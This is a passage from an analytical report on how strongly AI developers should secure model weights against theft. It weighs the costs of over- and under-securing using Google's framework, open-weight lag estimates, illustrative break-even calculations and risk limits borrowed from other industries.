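Thieves can also use a stolen model to build others, for example by having it write training data or design experiments. Google warns that if a highly capable model is stolen, someone is more likely to use it to develop other dangerous abilities. The new models would remain even if the police later found and deleted every stolen copy.

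Nobody knows how much trust a company would lose after a theft, because no deliberate theft has been publicly confirmed. A serious theft from one AI company could also lead to strict rules for all of them, including those with good security. Something similar happened after the anthrax letters. According to Morse, the spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, and that finding strongly influenced new rules against insider threats at every laboratory that held the most dangerous agents.

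A company that discovers a theft cannot get the secret back, but it can warn likely victims and help software makers look for flaws. If it never finds out, it can't do either, and it may keep making plans that depend on a lead it has lost.

### What limits the harm

A thief needs chips to run the model. The H100s that Wang and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so loading 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 25 of them. At the assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that is $50 an hour, which many criminal groups could afford. Automating AI research would take far more chips, because the thief would also need them for the experiments the model designed. The need for compute therefore limits the use of a stolen model for AI research more than its use for advice on weapons.

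Time also limits what a thief gains, because a stolen model offers little extra once anyone can download one that is just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how long that takes. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on an index of general ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

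Epoch AI made an earlier estimate of general ability. For hacking, AISI compared models on its own tests, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index.

| Source | Ability | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can do | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
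| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

All these figures understate how far ahead a thief could be, because they are measured from the closed model's public release. Suppose someone steals the hypothetical company's base model in December and the company releases the finished version in March. If public models match it three to seven months later, the thief will have had the weights for six to ten months, though they would have to do the post-training themselves.

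The lag could also be longer for the abilities that matter most. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the recent leap by Claude Mythos Preview, or how far behind they are in other fields. None of these estimates covers biological weapons.

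If public models catch up within months, preventing a theft may only delay the danger. But that delay is useful, because AISI expects defenders to use it to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

The short lag also makes delaying a release expensive. If the company had a model equal to the best available and held it back for 93 days to finish its security, then by Raschka's measure the model would be no better at launch than one people could download for free.

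### How Google weighs the two costs

Google's framework has the plainest published comparison of the harms of too much security and too little, though it gives no figures for either. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but recommends only level 2+, which is not meant to stop them. Google reasons that automated defences and changes in society could reduce the harm after a theft, so higher security is probably not worth "the resulting costs to innovation".

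Google makes a similar argument about models that can manipulate people on a large scale. It expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society could defend itself, but calls this assessment exploratory.

Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. A thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones, with long-lasting consequences. But Google stops short of a costlier level because it expects much of the acceleration to come from combining models with the company's own ways of working, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights.

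If a model could fully automate the work of a research team, a thief with enough compute might quickly use it to develop far more dangerous abilities. Google therefore recommends SL4 for such a model, despite "substantial innovation costs".

The argument about cyberattacks is the weakest of these. People can adapt to a theft only if they know about it, and a government that had stolen such a model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Defence can also be slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so attackers could learn from the fixes before most people had them.

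The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both sides of this dispute. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Papadatos, a critic of open weights, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Even if defenders eventually win, a thief could do a lot of damage in the first few months. Google's reasoning is convincing for a model slightly ahead of public ones, but not for one far ahead of them, like Mythos Preview.

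The case for accepting only modest security for models that could manipulate people is better, because a campaign to change many people's beliefs takes time and leaves public traces. Google's reason for stopping at SL3 for accelerated research may weaken as models improve, since a stolen model might help the thief rebuild the missing software and working methods. Google's case for SL4 is the strongest, because a thief who could automate AI research might build a better model before public ones caught up with the stolen one, so the short lag would offer little reassurance.

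Google also treats security measures as though they all slow innovation equally, but some slow it much less than others. For example, a company could encrypt a model while it is answering questions without restricting where its researchers travel. Similarly, Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it is reasonable to worry that protection against states would slow research too much, but argues that weights in particular are a good thing to protect. Google says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends, so it may already use some of the less disruptive measures.

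### Which mistake is easier to notice and correct?

| | Over-securing | Under-securing |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the company, its staff and its customers, but also outside researchers | The company if it loses its lead, and the victims if someone misuses the model |
| When people notice | Delays and extra costs within days or weeks | Possibly years after a theft, or never |
| What the company can correct | It can relax its rules, but not recover lost time | It can protect later models, but not recall the stolen one |

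A company that secures a model too weakly saves money, while people outside it bear much of the risk. Managers also hear every week from researchers frustrated by strict security, but not from the people a stolen model might harm, who don't know they are at risk. Both factors are likely to push a company towards too little protection.

Some of the harm from too much security is hard to see, because nobody records the experiments that researchers never proposed or the people who never applied for a job. It is also hard to tell whether a strict rule was necessary. American laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. This may be because security prevented thefts or because nobody attempted one.

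Excessive rules can also last for years. In 2005, the US government applied the same controls to every pathogen and toxin on its list, although some were far more dangerous than others. Government advisers recommended in 2009 that it shorten the list or divide it by risk. A presidential order in 2010 led it to reserve the strictest requirements for 13 agents. By then, researchers working with less dangerous agents had spent at least five years under the same controls as those working with the most dangerous.

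## How should the two kinds of error be weighed when abilities are uncertain?

A farmer who fears a frost can compare the cost of covering the crop with the crop's value multiplied by the chance of frost. The hypothetical company can weigh too much security against too little in the same way, even though it doesn't know whether its next model will be dangerous.

### A break-even probability

On average, moving from SL3 to SL4 is worth the cost if

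p × d × H > S

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous enough to need SL4.
- d is the amount by which SL4 cuts the probability of theft.
- H is the average harm if someone steals a dangerous model.
- S is the cost of the extra security, including slower research.

The left side is the harm that SL4 prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d × H gives the break-even probability, S / (d × H). If p is higher than this, the company should pay for SL4.

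These figures are all invented. Suppose SL4 costs $500 million more than SL3 and cuts the chance of theft over the next year from 12% to 2%, so d is 0.10. Suppose also that H is $100 billion, perhaps because a thief has a one-in-five chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The break-even probability is then $500 million / (0.10 × $100 billion), or 5%.

If the company's forecast gives a 15% chance that the model will need SL4, the extra security prevents $1.5 billion of harm on average, three times its cost. There is still an 85% chance that the model won't need SL4, so later finding that it didn't wouldn't show that the decision was wrong.

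The answer changes if public models soon catch up. If harm builds up at $10 billion a month until anyone can download an equally good model, H is $100 billion for a ten-month lead and $20 billion for a two-month lead. At $20 billion, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and the company should stay at SL3. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the leading American models. If a theft gave a Chinese group that much of a head start, the break-even probability would be about 6–7%. A thief who used the model to automate AI research might stay ahead for much longer.

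The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only its own losses of $5 billion, the break-even probability is 100%, so SL4 would only just pay for itself even if the company were certain that the model was dangerous.

### Which figure matters most?

Doubling p, d or H has the same effect on the comparison as halving S. The figure the company knows least about therefore matters most. In the table, one figure changes at a time while the others stay at $500 million, 0.10 and $100 billion.

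| Figure | Invented range | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra security (S) | $250 million to $1 billion | 2.5% to 10% |
| Cut in the chance of theft (d) | 0.20 to 0.02 | 2.5% to 25% |
| Harm from theft (H) | $1 trillion to $10 billion | 0.5% to 50% |

The company can estimate S fairly well by asking builders for prices and testing restrictions on one team. It knows less about d because experts disagree about how well the higher security levels work. H has the widest range because it depends on who steals the model, what they do with it, and how soon others catch up. The company would therefore learn more from studying likely thieves and the progress of public models than from refining its security budget.

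The value of p is also very uncertain in January, but the company can improve its estimate by testing the model.

### What a reassuring test changes

Suppose that, before testing, the company estimates a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Its test misses 30% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 60 of those would pass. Of the 800 harmless models, 720 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or about 7.7%. The other 140 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones would set off the alarm, so a model that does so has a 140 in 220 chance of being dangerous, or about 64%.

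If the break-even probability is 5%, the company should move to SL4 whatever the result of this test, so it has no reason to wait for the result before starting. If the break-even probability is 25%, the company should stay at SL3 after a pass and move to SL4 after an alarm.

A pass would bring the chance of danger below 5% only if the test missed fewer than about 19% of dangerous models. Passing a second test with the same error rates would lower the chance to 2.7% if the two tests' errors were independent. But if both tests used the same weak scaffold, they would probably miss the same abilities, and the second pass would lower the chance very little. The company also has to account for abilities that a thief could add later, and nobody has measured how often tests miss those.

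### The value of waiting

In practice, the company can put off part of the decision until it knows more, though the analysis so far has assumed that it must decide once and for all.

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by waiting. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner can't undo the clearing, but can leave the forest standing and clear it later. Waiting brings a benefit of 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable. If it doesn't, the owner can clear it and still get 140, whereas a promise to preserve it forever would have brought only 60. Waiting is worthwhile here because the owner learns more before deciding whether to clear the forest. If no new information is coming, the owner gains nothing by waiting.

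Waiting can also do permanent damage. In the OECD's example of global warming, a government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, but warming continues while it waits. Similarly, the company can't recover the money it spends on a secure building or recall a stolen model.

In January there are no weights to steal, so a delay exposes nothing, but it uses up time the company needs for building. Once training starts in September, every week of delay leaves a more capable checkpoint under the weaker protection.

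The value of waiting may matter less than other uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than correctly valuing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The company may likewise gain more from a better estimate of H than from perfect timing.

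### Buying slow measures early

The company can split the $500 million. Suppose $150 million pays for a building and chips that can support SL4, which take years to put in place. The other $350 million is the cost of restrictions on staff and the slower research that follows, and the company can impose those within weeks. It now has three plans:

- It can stay at SL3 throughout.
- It can adopt all of SL4 from the start.
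- It can buy the slow part now and impose the restrictions only if the test raises an alarm.

Under the third plan, the test described above raises an alarm 22% of the time, so the average cost is $150 million plus 22% of $350 million, or $227 million. The plan protects the model in the 14% of cases where it is dangerous and the test detects this. The table shows the average harm prevented minus the cost, assuming the company imposes the restrictions before anyone steals the model.

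| Harm from theft | Stay at SL3 | All of SL4 from the start | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | −$300 million | −$87 million |
| $20 billion | 0 | −$100 million | +$53 million |
| $100 billion | 0 | +$1.5 billion | +$1.17 billion |

On these figures, preparing first is the best plan if H is between about $16 billion and $46 billion. Below that range, the company should stay at SL3. Above it, the dangerous models that the test misses cost more than the company saves by holding back the restrictions.

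Without the building, an alarm in October would come too late to help, so the $150 million pays for the ability to respond to one. The spending is also better value than it appears in the table, since later runs can use the same building and chips.

The third plan depends on a quick response. If a third of the risk of theft came before the company imposed the restrictions, the harm prevented in the $20 billion row would fall from $280 million to $187 million. That is less than the plan's cost, so the company would do better to stay at SL3. To respond quickly enough, the company should test early and practise the switch.

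The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also puts the slow measures first and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions. Its building requirements depend on the threat. A company that worries only about the theft of weights and encryption keys has to meet different requirements from one that also wants to stop sabotage and the theft of research methods, so a company should decide which threats it cares about before hiring an architect.

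The company should immediately adopt measures that are quick to introduce and impose little burden, such as encrypting stored checkpoints. It can hold off on measures that are quick to introduce but burdensome, such as requiring approval for every experiment.

Managers who have postponed an unpopular restriction once may find a reason to postpone it again, so the company should set the trigger for the restrictions before the run. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Setting criteria in advance makes this harder.

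### Are the numbers too uncertain to multiply?

Nobody has measured p, d or H for a real model, and multiplying three guesses can make the result look more exact than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions that involve high uncertainty, harms that are hard to quantify, or effects on the public good.

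Ziosi and colleagues describe one alternative, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the one with the best average result. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

In the three-plan table, staying at SL3 is as much as $1.5 billion worse than the best plan. Adopting all of SL4 is never more than $300 million worse, and preparing first is never more than about $330 million worse. A company that had no idea which row was right would therefore have good reason to reject SL3. But this result depends on treating the $100 billion row as a real possibility. Someone who was sure that H, the harm from theft, was no more than $20 billion could reasonably stay at SL3, which in those rows is at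 most $53 million worse than the best plan. The comparison would at least let the two sides see that they disagree about H.

A company that refuses to estimate the numbers still makes a judgement, because staying at SL3 means acting as if p were below the break-even probability. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model. The company only needs to judge whether p is above or below the break-even probability. If that probability is 5%, the decision is the same whether p is 15% or 40%.

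A company could also choose its estimates to get the answer it wants, for example by assuming that public models will catch up within two months. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps and letting regulators check the results. Here, one group could estimate p and another d and H, without seeing each other's conclusions. Koessler and colleagues still consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and would use them as one consideration among several. That seems right for the break-even calculation too.

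### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

Anthropic will not commit unilaterally to roughly SL4 security, because less careful competitors might then lead AI development. Its July 2026 policy adds that a careful developer that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research, so pausing could leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

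The company can include this argument in its calculation. Suppose SL4 would slow it down enough for a less careful rival to overtake it, and the company puts the resulting harm at $1 billion. S rises to $1.5 billion, and with H at $100 billion the break-even probability rises from 5% to 15%. If the rival also has an equally capable model with a 30% chance of being stolen, SL4 prevents only 70% as much harm, so d falls to 0.07 and the break-even probability rises to about 21%. A company that thought its model had a 20% chance of being dangerous would then stay at SL3, although it would have chosen SL4 without the competition.

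But the argument is much stronger against pausing a training run than against protecting the weights, because a theft also gives away the lead, possibly to the least careful group. Preparing a secure building alongside normal work need not delay the current run, so it adds little to S. The company could also easily exaggerate the $1 billion, because it has a commercial interest in believing the world is safer when it is ahead.

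A company can also be wrong to think that its own weak protection makes no difference when its competitors' protection is weak. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, total risk would stay the same only under certain conditions. Accidents such as harmful health advice probably become more common as a model gains users, so a second careless company adds to them. GovAI warns that standards could collapse suddenly if one company dropped them and led many others to follow, or erode through small increases in risk that nobody notices.

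Whether anyone would notice depends partly on which baseline developers use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If they use the second baseline, each dangerous release makes the next one look more acceptable.

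Competition is a good reason to seek common rules. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic notes that developers bound by credible safety rules would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. They would still need protection against everyone else.

### How much precaution is too much?

If H is large enough, even a tiny chance of danger justifies SL4. When H is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.05%, and few developers could show that the risk from a new model was lower than that. Critics can fairly object that this reasoning lets anyone justify any expense by imagining a bad enough disaster.

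Each further security step should prevent more expected harm than it costs. In this example, SL4 already reduces the chance of theft to 2%, so further security can reduce it by at most two percentage points. With a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and H at $100 billion, perfect security would prevent another $400 million of harm on average, so the company should not spend $2 billion on SL5 for this model. But if H were $10 trillion, perfect security would prevent another $40 billion, so this test doesn't limit spending if people can choose any value for H.

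British safety law requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that allows for extra caution but limits it. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk typically meets this standard once the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a company took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, it would pay up to $1.2 billion to prevent $400 million of harm. Critics call ALARP vague and say that it can hold back innovation and lead to harmful risk aversion.

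Many industries therefore combine ALARP with two fixed limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable no matter how much it costs to reduce. Between the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it can stop once the risk falls below the lower limit.

### Fixed limits on risk

Other industries have put numbers on these limits. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

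Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed similar limits for AI in *Responsible Scaling*, after comparing Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance. They used a survey of limits for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, in which the highest risk that authorities would accept ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The level authorities considered broadly acceptable was generally 100 times lower. *Responsible Scaling* suggested proportionally stricter limits for accidents that might kill 10,000 people or more.

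Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively recommended that a company require ASL-4 protection once a model's risk without safeguards exceeded a limit within the surveyed range, and ASL-3 at a risk 100 times lower. In 2023, Anthropic had suggested ASL-4 for models that became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The researchers cited an estimate that the yearly risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1% without AI. Under Anthropic's threshold, AI could therefore have added a risk 100 times higher than the survey's most lenient limit before ASL-4 applied. If the risk without AI rose to 10%, that threshold would have risen too, while a fixed limit on added risk would stay the same.

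Companies in other industries more often compare a limit with the risk that remains after safety measures. Suppose the company's model has passed its test, leaving a 7.7% chance that it is dangerous, and a thief with a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster of this size.

| Security | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 12% | About 1 in 2,200 |
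| SL4 | 2% | About 1 in 13,000 |

SL4 would keep the risk just below the most lenient limit in the survey, one in 10,000, but SL3 would not. Neither would come close to meeting the strictest limit. The limits differ by a factor of a million, so the choice of limit could matter more than anything the company learns from its tests.

With a fixed risk limit, the company doesn't have to assign a value to the harm from a disaster, but it still has to estimate p and the chance of theft. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds for most decisions. The risk limits would also give a reason for setting a threshold at one level of ability rather than another.

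AI developers have been reluctant to state such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it used vague terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The evaluation called for a maximum acceptable risk for each field, ideally in terms of probability and severity.

A company that sets its own limit can also choose a convenient one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would accept either a government body or an industry group, but warn that even strong limits may help little if only one company in a race adopts them.
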